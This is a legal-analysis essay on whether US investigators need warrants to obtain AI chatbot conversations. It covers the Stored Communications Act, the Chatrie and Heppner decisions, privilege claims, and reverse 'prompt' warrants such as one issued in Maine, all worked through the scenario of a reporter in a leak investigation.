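Even where the Act applies, a user has limited remedies. She can sue over a knowing or intentional violation and recover at least $1,000, but a company that relied in good faith on a warrant or grand jury subpoena has a complete defence. The Act also does not require courts to exclude evidence obtained by violating it, so if the agency got the reporter's chat with the wrong kind of order, she would need a constitutional argument to keep it out of a trial.

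### Business accounts and cloud hosts

Suppose the reporter's newsroom pays for a transcription app that uses an Anthropic model running in Google's cloud. The newsroom, the app's maker, Google and Anthropic might each have some of the data, and the SCA does not specify which of them investigators should approach first.

The Justice Department's written policy is to go to the business customer first, according to the Brookings article. The article summarises a proposal by the lawyer Jennifer Daskal to make this a legal requirement, with exceptions in certain circumstances, such as when the business itself is under suspicion. In a leak investigation, prosecutors might argue that the newsroom is under suspicion. The department's policy is easier to change than a statute, and it does not bind state or local police.

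If investigators bypass the newsroom and go to a company, that company may not have everything they need. A model maker that serves an app through an API may have the text in its logs but know only the app's developer as its customer. The app's maker would have to connect the text to the reporter. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* predicts that requests for this kind of AI data will affect many businesses, not just the largest chatbot providers.

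An employee has less control over a work account than over her own. The Act lets an RCS disclose content with the subscriber's consent, and the subscriber on a work account would usually be the employer. When the Act requires notice, the government must notify the "subscriber or customer", so the newsroom might learn of a demand that the reporter never hears about. The disclosure bar covers only services offered to the public, so it would probably not stop a newsroom that runs an internal chatbot from handing over the reporter's conversations.

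If the reporter runs an open-weight model on a rented cloud server, and the cloud company may access her data only to store and process it, the company fits the RCS definition better than OpenAI does. The bar on voluntary disclosure would therefore protect her more reliably than it protects a ChatGPT user. But the text of the Act would let investigators demand the content with a subpoena and notice, without waiting 180 days. Her best protection from a subpoena would be the Constitution or the cloud company's insistence on a warrant.

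### Private lawsuits

The SCA has no exception for civil lawsuits, so courts have refused to enforce private litigants' subpoenas to providers for the content of customers' messages. According to Colorado Lawyer, courts are likely to treat chatbot companies the same way. But the Act allows providers to give non-content records to anyone except a government, so a litigant may still be able to get account details.

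Litigants who want the conversation itself can ask the user for it. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, a federal court held that the SCA did not excuse the city from producing text messages stored by its pager company, because the city had the right to obtain them. In a 2012 case, another court made a litigant consent to the release of his stored email. A ChatGPT user who can export her history would probably have to produce relevant chats, unless a privilege protected them. A government agency that sues someone can request that person's chats under the same discovery rules, without a warrant.

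The few decisions involving chatbots do not yet show a clear pattern. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI was the defendant in her case, as it was when the New York Times obtained 20 million conversations. But suing the provider does not by itself remove the bar on disclosure. In a 2008 case against YouTube, a federal court found no exception for civil discovery. A New York judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records in a private lawsuit, but did so because the chats were protected legal work, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

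## Whether the US Constitution requires a warrant for chats

If a court held that the Stored Communications Act does not cover OpenAI, or that the Act lets the agency use a subpoena, the reporter would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment. The amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence of a crime is usually reasonable only if a judge has issued a warrant. But the amendment applies only if the government has conducted a constitutional "search." The Supreme Court has not decided whether collecting someone's chats from a company is a search. Its June 29, 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, about phone location data, makes it much more likely that collecting chats is one.

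### The third-party doctrine

Courts used to ask whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that FBI agents had conducted a search when they recorded a man's phone calls with a device attached to the outside of a public phone booth, even though they had not entered the booth. Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person seeks to keep private, if society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

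In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they hand to a business. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned a bank customer's cancelled cheques and deposit slips. The Court reasoned that he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would share it with the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company needs to connect the call. Lawyers call this rule the third-party doctrine.

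Applied literally, the third-party doctrine would leave ChatGPT users with no constitutional protection, since every prompt goes to OpenAI. It would do the same to email users, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit declined to apply it that way. According to *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, by the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), the court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored by a commercial provider. The government therefore needs a warrant for the text, and the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows anything less. Large providers insist on warrants because of *Warshak*, but the ruling binds federal courts in only four states.

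The Supreme Court made its own exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that the police conduct a search when they collect seven days or more of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The Court treated these records differently from cheques and dialled numbers because they reveal far more about a person's life, and because the customer does not really "share" them, since a phone creates them whenever it connects to the network. But the Court described its decision as narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

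### What the Court decided in *Chatrie*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

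The police had a warrant, but the government argued that they hadn't needed one. Six of the nine justices disagreed, and five of them joined the opinion by Justice Elena Kagan. She held that collecting the data was a search and sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this unusual warrant was valid.

Kagan applied both of the reasons from *Carpenter*. Google's Location History was more revealing than the records in that case because it recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, usually to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The government replied that the police had taken only two hours of data, but Kagan wrote that where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies regardless of how much information officers obtain. She pointed out that the agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of calls. If the same holds for chats,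 the agency could not avoid the warrant requirement by asking for a single conversation.

Her second reason was that users had not "truly shared" their location "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it". The government stressed that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly urged people to enable it without telling them how often or how precisely it would record their movements. She added that almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email or saving a photo, requires them to opt in to some service, and that they do not give up their privacy by doing these ordinary things.

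Kagan added that Location History was like a personal journal, which users consulted and could edit. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as his own even if Google stores them.

### Applying *Chatrie* to a prompt

The first reason favours the reporter. Location data might show that she and her source were in the same building one afternoon in March, but she wrote in her prompt that they met and that the source gave her the document. Suarez and Mieczkowski observe that people often write paragraphs to a chatbot, revealing motives and states of mind that they would not type into a search box.

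Location History ran all day in the background, whereas a chat history contains only what the user chose to type or upload, so Kagan's worry about a "virtual panopticon" applies less to chats. But a wiretap also captures only what people choose to say, and courts have treated wiretapping as a search since *Katz*.

The second reason is harder to apply. The reporter did want OpenAI's system to use her words, because it could not have answered her otherwise. A prosecutor could argue that this is sharing in Kagan's sense, and could quote OpenAI in support. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy lawsuit, arguing that the user had accepted terms under which her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties".

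But people who turned on Location History also wanted Google to use their data, so that they could get a map of their past trips, live updates on their commute and recommendations based on their habits. The Court still held that they had not truly shared it. So wanting a company's software to process data to provide a service cannot be enough to count as sharing that data. Kagan's comparison with stored documents supports this reading, since someone who runs a spelling check on an online document wants the provider's software to process every word. A chatbot does much more with the text, but it is hard to see why that should reduce the user's privacy.

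The company's terms probably don't settle the matter either. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in dissent that Google tells users it may use their location for advertising and share it with law enforcement, but this did not persuade the majority. Still, chatbot terms can go further. The *Warshak* court left open whether a provider could defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would audit, inspect and monitor their email. OpenAI's policy allows monitoring, and people read some chats. That would be a good first argument for the government if it wanted to distinguish a ChatGPT account from an email account.

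The government could also stress that the Court ruled only on location data. Kagan's comparison with email does not bind lower courts, because she did not need it to decide the case. Much of her reasoning is about phones, and the reporter typed her prompt on a laptop. The type of device should matter little, because a document stored with Google is the same document whether its owner opens it on a phone or a computer.

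Legal scholars on different sides of *Chatrie* give some support to protecting stored chats. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, concludes that people now have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records they store with a company for their own purposes, even if they agreed to share the data with the company. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government, arguing that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History and probably lacked enough control over the records. But Kerr accepts that people have Fourth Amendment rights in online "virtual private lockers", and a chat history that the user can reopen, export and delete looks rather like one.

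A court that accepted all this would still have to decide whether to protect the records associated with the chat. The reporter's payment details and login times resemble the records in *Miller* and *Smith*, which the Court has not overruled. The status of a safety flag is less clear. OpenAI's systems would have created it for the company's own purposes, and the reporter could not see or edit it, so it is not much like a personal journal. But the phone companies in *Carpenter* also created their location records for their own purposes, and the Court protected those. There is a reasonable argument for giving the same protection to a flag that reveals the subject of a conversation.

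### Chats as property

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed in *Chatrie* that the police had conducted a search, but he rejected the *Katz* test because he thought judges have no reliable way of knowing which expectations of privacy are reasonable. He would instead ask whether the government had searched one of the "papers" or "effects" that the Fourth Amendment mentions. When the amendment was adopted, he wrote, "effects" meant personal property of nearly any kind.

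Gorsuch found that Chatrie's location data was his property. Google's agreement called it the user's information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it. The laws of Virginia and many other states also treat computer data as property. Chatrie still owned the data even though Google stored it and could use it for certain purposes, just as someone who gives his car keys to a valet still owns the car.

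Gorsuch's property approach suits chats well. The reporter wrote the prompt, and she can export or delete the conversation. Letting OpenAI use her words would not by itself defeat her claim, because an owner can let somebody else use her property for a limited purpose. A company's right to train on a chat would complicate her claim, but Gorsuch said a person does not need complete ownership or exclusive control. No other justice joined his opinion, so her lawyer would have to argue privacy as well as property.

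Alito answered that even if Chatrie owned the files, he did not own the historical facts in them. Google had used the files to make a spreadsheet of where people had been, and the police received only the spreadsheet. Alito imagined a criminal who writes a private memoir and gives it to a proofreader. In his view, the police would not be searching the author's property if they asked the proofreader whether the author had been at the scene of the crime.

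This objection is much weaker if the agency demands the reporter's whole conversation, because it would then get a copy of what she wrote. But if the agency asked OpenAI only whether she had uploaded the leaked document, a yes or no might be all it needed, and by Alito's reasoning that answer would disclose a fact she did not own.

### Where the boundary lies now

Alito's larger complaint was that nobody can tell where the third-party doctrine still applies. Card payments can reveal a person's religion, politics and medical history, and few people can live without them, yet under *Miller* the police can still get bank records without a warrant. He asked what would happen to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. He thought the old doctrine covered all of them, but predicted that the majority's reasoning might soon extend to every form of digital surveillance.

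No other justice joined that part of his dissent, but the criticism is fair. Kagan did not explain how to distinguish a revealing bank statement from a revealing location record. For chats, the most useful guide she offered is whether users regard the material as their own. That would protect a saved conversation but not a list of card payments, though judges could reasonably disagree about a search history.

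In December 2025, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution protects search histories in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*. The police suspected that a man who committed a sexual assault had looked up his victim on Google beforehand, and they obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify anyone who had searched for her name or address. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025) reports that three of the seven justices found no constitutional protection for the searches. A fourth said she would agree if the case required her to decide the question, but it did not, so there was no majority on this point.

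According to Kim, in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)*, the three justices reasoned that using the internet is voluntary in a way that generating phone location records is not. They limited their conclusion to general, "unprotected" searches. Donohue dissented in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), writing that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy when they use Google's search engine.

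*Kurtz* is the closest contrary authority, because a search query resembles a prompt in that a person types it and sends it to a company to get an answer. But its distinction between voluntary and involuntary use is hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, in which Kagan refused to make constitutional protection depend on whether someone had opted in to a particular feature. Pennsylvania's courts could still follow *Kurtz* on their state constitution, which the three justices also interpreted. By contrast, Colorado's highest court held in *People v. Seymour* (2023) that its state constitution protects Google search history.

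### What courts have said about chat logs

As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. Suarez and Mieczkowski still considered the law unsettled in July, after *Chatrie*.

The closest reported case in the meantime was *United States v. Kim*, a securities-fraud prosecution in Manhattan. On June 15, 2026, Kim asked the court to block a government demand to OpenAI for his ChatGPT records, arguing that it was too broad and would expose privileged communications with his lawyer. Inner City Press (2026) reported that Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she ruled. She then refused to block the demand, but did not decide whether any of the material was privileged, so Kim could still raise privilege later for specific chats. Kim had learned of the demand in time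 to object, which the reporter could not do if a gag order barred OpenAI from disclosing it.

*Kim* does not answer the constitutional question, because the government already had a warrant. The federal government also had a warrant when it demanded a ChatGPT user's data in Maine. As long as investigators get warrants for chats, no judge has to decide whether they need them. A ruling will probably come only when investigators use something weaker, such as a subpoena, or when a user challenges a defective warrant and the government replies that it never needed one, as it did in *Chatrie*.

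Even if the Constitution requires a warrant, the police do not need one when the user consents. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect gave officers his phone passcode and permission to search, and they found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. Officers may also act without a warrant in some emergencies. Otherwise they need probable cause for a warrant. In a leak investigation, an agency could show this if it had good reason to believe that a reporter had discussed the leaked document with ChatGPT.

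### Privilege is a separate question

The Fourth Amendment governs how the police may get a document, which is a separate question from whether the document is privileged. A privilege keeps certain communications out of legal proceedings, even if they contain useful evidence, and it determines whether the police may read a document or use it in court. Some people assume that their chats are privileged because they think a chatbot is legally equivalent to a lawyer or therapist. But a chat that is not privileged may still require a warrant, and officers with a valid warrant can seize even a privileged letter to a lawyer.

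In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) dealt only with privilege. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude after learning that he was under investigation. He wrote reports outlining his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers, who had not asked him to use Claude. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these conversations. The government agreed not to read them until the judge ruled.

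Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply. He thought it was enough that Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, though he called this a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

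Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit or criminal case. Rakoff rejected this argument too, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. He disagreed with a 2021 decision in which a judge from the same federal district had protected material prepared without a lawyer's direction.

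Other judges have given chatbot conversations more protection. The New York judge who quashed a private litigant's subpoena for ChatGPT records relied on the work-product doctrine, according to The Law Reporters. A court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman who was representing herself, and treated the chatbot as a tool rather than another person, according to RoboRhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence*. These rulings conflict with *Heppner* less than they first appear to. The Michigan plaintiff was doing her own legal work, while Heppner had lawyers and did his without being asked to by them. Both rulings also came in civil cases, where the federal work-product rule expressly covers documents that a party prepares for herself.

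Subject to Inquiry (2026), a legal blog, points out that Rakoff's discussion of confidentiality follows the familiar logic that people lose protection by sharing information with a third party. Prosecutors may therefore cite *Heppner* to argue that chats have no Fourth Amendment protection, but the case is weak support for that argument. The FBI got the documents from Heppner's home, not from Anthropic, under a warrant he did not challenge. Rakoff also wrote four months before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court protected users whose provider had told them it might share their data.

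Using a local model would have solved only part of Heppner's problem. No company would have received his prompts, so Rakoff could not have relied on a privacy policy. But the model still would not have been a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers still would not have asked for the reports. The FBI could still have found them on his computer.

### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while his company was fighting the order to preserve deleted chats. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

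The law professor Ira Robbins opposed the idea in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which Rakoff quoted. Robbins argued that recognised privileges depend on a trusting relationship between people. A lawyer owes duties to the client and can be professionally disciplined for betraying a confidence, but a chatbot has no such duties.

Rakoff also considered a narrower argument, that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. He replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged. That is true, but it doesn't explain his holding that putting already privileged information into Claude destroys the privilege. Lawyers routinely store confidential files with cloud companies without losing the privilege. Rakoff's answer depended on Anthropic's policy, so a business account with stricter terms might lead to a different result.

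A new privilege could help people who use a chatbot to prepare for a meeting with a lawyer or to discuss an illness. It would help the reporter much less unless it covered nearly every conversation, because she was asking about a leaked document rather than seeking legal or medical advice. A privilege that broad would also keep useful evidence from courts in many cases, including some where the user had asked for help with a crime. Legislators could make exceptions, as they do for other privileges, but an ordinary user's protection would then depend on those exceptions.

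### When an invalid warrant still produces evidence

Even if an agency violated the Fourth Amendment in obtaining chats, a court might admit them as evidence. The usual remedy is the exclusionary rule, which keeps unlawfully obtained evidence out of a criminal trial. But in *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court created a good-faith exception for officers who reasonably rely on a warrant that turns out to be invalid.

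The exception does not apply if officers knowingly or recklessly put false statements in their application, if the judge approved it without properly reviewing it, if it contained almost no supporting facts, or if the warrant was so plainly defective that no reasonable officer would rely on it. These are hard for a defendant to prove, especially when the police used a new method that no court has ruled unlawful.

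A court can find a Fourth Amendment violation and still admit the evidence. The first judge to consider Chatrie's case found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. Justice Alito put Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence excluded at virtually zero, while Justice Kagan noted that the appeals court was free to look at the issue again. In *Warshak*, the court found a violation but admitted the emails because the agents had relied on the Stored Communications Act. In *Seymour*, Colorado's judges found the warrant defective but admitted the evidence.

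Cushing (2026), in *SCOTUS Hands Down Limited 4th Amendment Win In Geofence Warrant Case*, complains that the first person to suffer a new kind of violation sets the precedent, while the government is excused because no precedent existed. The same could easily happen to the first defendants who challenge defective warrants for chats. An agency that used only a subpoena would have a weaker excuse than the agents in *Warshak* had, because it would know about both *Warshak* and *Chatrie*.

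The exclusionary rule is even less useful in a leak investigation. It applies mainly in criminal trials, so an agency that wanted only to identify and dismiss the source might never have to defend the search in court. If prosecutors charged the source, the source generally could not have the reporter's chats excluded, because a defendant may not rely on a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights.

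## Warrants that start from a prompt and ask who wrote it

If the agency didn't know who the reporter was, it could look for her with a reverse warrant requiring OpenAI to search its users' chats for a passage from the leaked document. US investigators have obtained at least one warrant that described a ChatGPT user by what he typed and what the model answered.

### The Maine case

Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the US Department of Homeland Security, had been trying since 2019 to identify a suspected administrator of at least 15 forums that carried images of child sexual abuse. The forums ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses, and had at least 300,000 users, according to Heise's *Precedent*. While chatting with an undercover agent on one of the forums, the suspect mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its answers.

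The prompts had nothing to do with the alleged crimes. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* quotes one: "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?" The suspect had also made a request about a 200,000-word poem and pasted the result into the forum chat. It was part of a comic poem in the style of Donald Trump about loving the Village People's song "Y.M.C.A." The agents put this material in an affidavit and got a warrant from a federal court in Maine.

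The warrant covered the user's other ChatGPT conversations, the names and addresses linked to the account, and any payment data, according to a Forbes report quoted in Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. Gizmodo reported that the agents did not ask for identifying information because they believed they already knew who the man was. That is hard to reconcile with the demand for names and addresses reported by Forbes, which had read the warrant. OpenAI responded with an Excel spreadsheet whose contents are not public.

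The agents identified the suspect without needing the spreadsheet. He had told the undercover agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, his father had served in Afghanistan, and he was too overweight for the military to employ him. Recruiters told the agents about an applicant who had been over the weight limit at his first interview, in about June or July 2025, and had since met it. These clues led the agents to a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein Air Base in Germany. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to advertise and distribute abuse material, in a case that the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) calls *U.S. v. Hoehner*. OpenAI's data could still help prosecutors connect him to the forum account, but the case is poor evidence that prompt searches solve crimes that other methods cannot.

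Pfefferkorn, who is generally critical of reverse warrants, thinks this one was narrow enough. The affidavit gave ample reason to believe that the person who wrote the prompts ran the forums, so the agents had probable cause against a particular person even though they didn't know his name. They also asked only for the account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy answers, which made a false match very unlikely. The answers were especially useful because a chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so two people who make the same request will almost never get the same long poem.

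### What OpenAI can search

Pfefferkorn points out that if OpenAI can find the one account that entered a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered it. She adds that producing such a list would break the company's rule that a demand must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". OpenAI hasn't explained how it searches for a phrase, how far back it can look, or whether free and paid accounts differ.

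A company can trace text to its users on a very large scale, as Google does for keyword warrants, which ask who searched for a particular term. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Google's employees write a text query and run it against billions of daily search records. The results often include longer searches that contain the same words. Google removes the account identifiers before giving the results to the police, who pick out the entries they consider relevant. Google then names those users if the warrant allows it, or waits for a second warrant.

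OpenAI can search only the chats it still has. The suspect in Maine was talking to the undercover agent in July and August 2025, when the order in the New York Times case prevented OpenAI from erasing consumer chats, so agents could probably have obtained his chats with ChatGPT even if he had deleted them that summer. Under OpenAI's ordinary 30-day rule, a search for the reporter's prompt would normally miss it if she had deleted the chat more than a month earlier.

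### How many innocent people a search returns

An example shows how much the search terms matter. Suppose the agency asks OpenAI to search six weeks of chats from 1.2 billion accounts, roughly the number of people who use ChatGPT each week. The other figures are illustrative assumptions.

The agency picks a distinctive sentence from the leaked document, one that only someone who has seen the document is likely to type. But 200 officials received the document legitimately, and ten of them (5%) pasted it into a personal ChatGPT account to get a summary. The search finds those ten officials as well as the reporter. If it also covers the weeks after her newspaper prints the sentence, it finds readers who asked ChatGPT about the article.

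The agency might instead ask who had typed a common question, such as whether it is illegal to leak a government document.

| What OpenAI searches for | Assumed matches | Accounts returned |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence, before publication | 5% of 200 officials, plus the reporter | 11 |
| The sentence, after publication | One account in a million | About 1,200 |
| The common question, worldwide | One account in 100,000 | 12,000 |
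| The common question, among 3 million accounts near the agency | One account in 100,000 | 30 |

Limiting the common question to one area makes the list much shorter, but if there was only one source, at least 29 of those 30 people are innocent. The real number would probably be higher, because people who work near a government agency have more reason to ask about leaks. The reporter would not be on the list, because she asked ChatGPT about abbreviations and public records.

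The search for the unpublished sentence most resembles the Maine warrant, and it would expose the journalist. A narrow search protects unrelated users, but not a journalist whose prompt investigators are looking for. The search would also put ten officials under suspicion of leaking a document they had only summarised.

Demands about a topic are broader still. *Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Graham, 2026) gives the example of asking who chatted about setting fire to a building in a certain area at a certain time. Some of the people identified by such a demand might have been writing fiction, role-playing, exaggerating or just curious. To search by topic rather than exact phrase, a company would probably need software to classify conversations, and the software's mistakes would identify more innocent people. The topic may also be sensitive. EFF mentions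 prompts about getting abortion pills and staying safe at a protest.

### What happened with geofence warrants

Geofence warrants, like the one in *Chatrie*, ask a company which phones were near a place at a certain time. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By 2021 they made up more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Apple, which did not have a comparable database, reported receiving 36 in 2022.

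Prompt warrants could spread in the same way, now that investigators know OpenAI has complied with one. Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney now a partner at Winston & Strawn, expects "a lot more warrants" like the one in Maine.

Google worked with law enforcement on a three-step procedure meant to limit what the police learned about bystanders. In *Chatrie*, this procedure cut the list from 19 users to nine and then three, but the warrant did not say how officers should choose whom to investigate further. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that the officers had first wanted more data and account details for all 19, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even the data on the nine users showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

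Appearing on such a list can have serious consequences. Graham cites two men, Zachary McCoy and Jorge Molina, who were falsely accused after geofence searches and needed lawyers to clear themselves.

In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The government told the Supreme Court that Google had deleted the data from its central database by the end of that month, except any it might have kept for earlier demands. This change did more to stop these searches than any court had, but it affected only Google. In a Wisconsin case that Graham describes, two warrants for another kind of phone location data identified 44,000 devices.

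OpenAI would find it harder to copy Google's solution. A phone can record its own movements and display them on a map without sending them to a company. OpenAI could keep saved chats on users' devices, but a hosted model would still have to receive each prompt to answer it.

### Is searching everyone's data a general warrant?

The framers wrote the Fourth Amendment to prevent general warrants, which had let British officers search colonists' homes without naming a suspect or a place. Critics say reverse warrants are similar, because a company has to search everyone's data to find a few matches.

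The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi (the Fifth Circuit) accepted this argument in *United States v. Smith* (2024). It held that geofence warrants are general warrants because Google had to search 592 million accounts without a description of a particular suspect, even though the search ended with a short list. The court still admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith.

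In *People v. Seymour*, Colorado's highest court considered a keyword warrant from the investigation of a fatal house fire. Police had asked Google who searched for the house's address in the two weeks before the fire, and the results led to five IP addresses. The defendant argued that the warrant was too broad because Google had to search its entire database. The court rejected this argument, reasoning that the search terms acted as a filter and made the search much less intrusive, but it found the warrant defective for another reason.

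The Maine warrant would probably satisfy the *Seymour* court, since its terms were even more specific than an address. It might also survive *Smith* because, although OpenAI presumably had to search many people's chats, the agents were looking for one person whose conduct they had described in detail. The agency's search for a sentence from the leaked document is harder to defend under *Smith*, because the agency would be describing a text rather than a known user. A search for everyone who asked about leaking would fail under *Smith*, and the government would struggle to call it a useful filter under *Seymour*.

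*Seymour* better describes what happens to most users. If a computer checks a chat for a sentence, finds nothing and moves on, nobody has learned anything about that user. But this makes the search terms very important, and the police write them. A judge who sees only the proposed phrase may not know whether it will match five accounts or 12,000.

### The case for banning reverse searches, and the case for keeping them

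Ohm (2026) argues in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act* that reverse searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment and that the Act probably does not authorise them. If he is right about the Act, the Maine warrant may have had no valid statutory basis, because the agent's affidavit relied on the Act.

Ohm proposes that Congress ban all reverse searches except the types it specifically permits, which at first would be only geofence warrants. To get one, investigators would have to show that they were investigating a serious crime and that the search was necessary, as they do for a wiretap. A judge would supervise each step of Google's procedure, and the law would cap the number of people a company could identify. The proposal would prevent the dragnets that Graham describes. But unless Congress added an exception for prompts, it might also prohibit a search like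 the one in Maine, which posed little risk to anyone except the suspect.

Investigators can reply that some crimes leave few other leads. In *Chatrie*, witnesses and cameras showed only that the robber had approached from beside a church and seemed to be talking on a phone. In *Seymour*, the arsonist might well have looked up the house before setting fire to it. The government also argues that it needs probable cause only to believe that the company holds information that will help solve the crime, not probable cause against every user.

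Older law gives this argument some support. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), a case about the search of a student newspaper's offices, the Supreme Court held that police may search the property of someone they do not suspect if they have reason to believe it contains evidence. But that search was of one place, and OpenAI's servers hold the private conversations of more than a billion people. It is also uncertain how often reverse searches work, as Justice Kagan noted about geofence warrants.

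### What *Chatrie* left undecided

The appeals court must now decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* had probable cause for each step and described specifically enough what the police could obtain. Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers chose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge. Requiring a second warrant before a company names anyone would address much of her concern.

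Deciding what probable cause means for a group is harder. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes a strict standard under which police would need probable cause to believe that everyone in the area had committed the crime, which would rule out most geofence warrants. At oral argument, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser standard, under which everyone in the area would have to be a likely suspect or witness. Courts could also judge each warrant on its own facts.

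Kavanaugh's idea suits geofence warrants better than warrants for a prompt, because a person near a bank during a robbery may have seen the robber, while asking ChatGPT the same question as a suspect doesn't make anyone a witness. If judges adopted his standard, they would have trouble justifying a search that returned thousands of people who shared an interest.

The agency would also have less evidence that anyone had used a chatbot. The agents in Maine knew that their suspect had used ChatGPT because he told them, whereas the agency knows only that someone leaked a document. Since many people use chatbots, it could guess that the source or a journalist had pasted the document into one, but a judge should want more than a guess before ordering a search of everyone's chats. In *Kurtz*, the Pennsylvania case about Google searches, the three justices who found no constitutional protection did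 not have to decide whether the police had enough evidence against the defendant individually.

The Congressional Research Service still described the decision in *Chatrie* as pending when it updated its report on September 15, 2026. In the meantime, the rules vary by state. According to Criminal Legal News, a California trial court excluded geofence evidence in *People v. Dawes* (2022) because it found that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment and the state's electronic privacy law. Utah generally requires a warrant for geofence data and has also restricted keyword warrants. Tech Policy Press recommends that other states follow a New York proposal to prohibit reverse location and keyword searches. To protect chatbot users, lawmakers would need to define "keyword" carefully, because a ban limited to search engines would still let police ask OpenAI who typed a particular sentence.

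## How AI companies answer demands, and how many they receive

Because much of the law on chatbot records is unsettled, a company's own rules often determine what kind of legal demand investigators must present. If OpenAI refuses to release the reporter's conversation without a warrant, the agency must either get one or ask a court to enforce a weaker demand. If the agency has probable cause, getting the warrant is usually quicker.

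### What happens to a demand

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires investigators to submit every request through an online portal called Kodex. The subpoena, court order or warrant must identify the account unambiguously, name a contact at the agency, describe the categories of records requested, and give the period they cover and the date they are due.

The agency could first have trouble identifying the account. On a separate page for private litigants, OpenAI (2026) warns that it may not be able to find an account from only a name, IP address, street address or phone number, and gives an email address as an example of what would help. If the same problem affects government requests, the agency would need to know which email address the reporter used to sign up. That would be harder to find out if she used an address only for this account than if she used the one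 on her business card.

OpenAI then checks that the demand is valid and legally sufficient for the type of data requested. A subpoena is enough for account details, but for content the company requires a "valid warrant or equivalent", and it doesn't define "equivalent". It provides only the data that the demand specifies. A warrant for one week of the reporter's chats should not produce her whole history, so what the agency receives depends heavily on how broadly it drafts the request and how much of it a judge approves.

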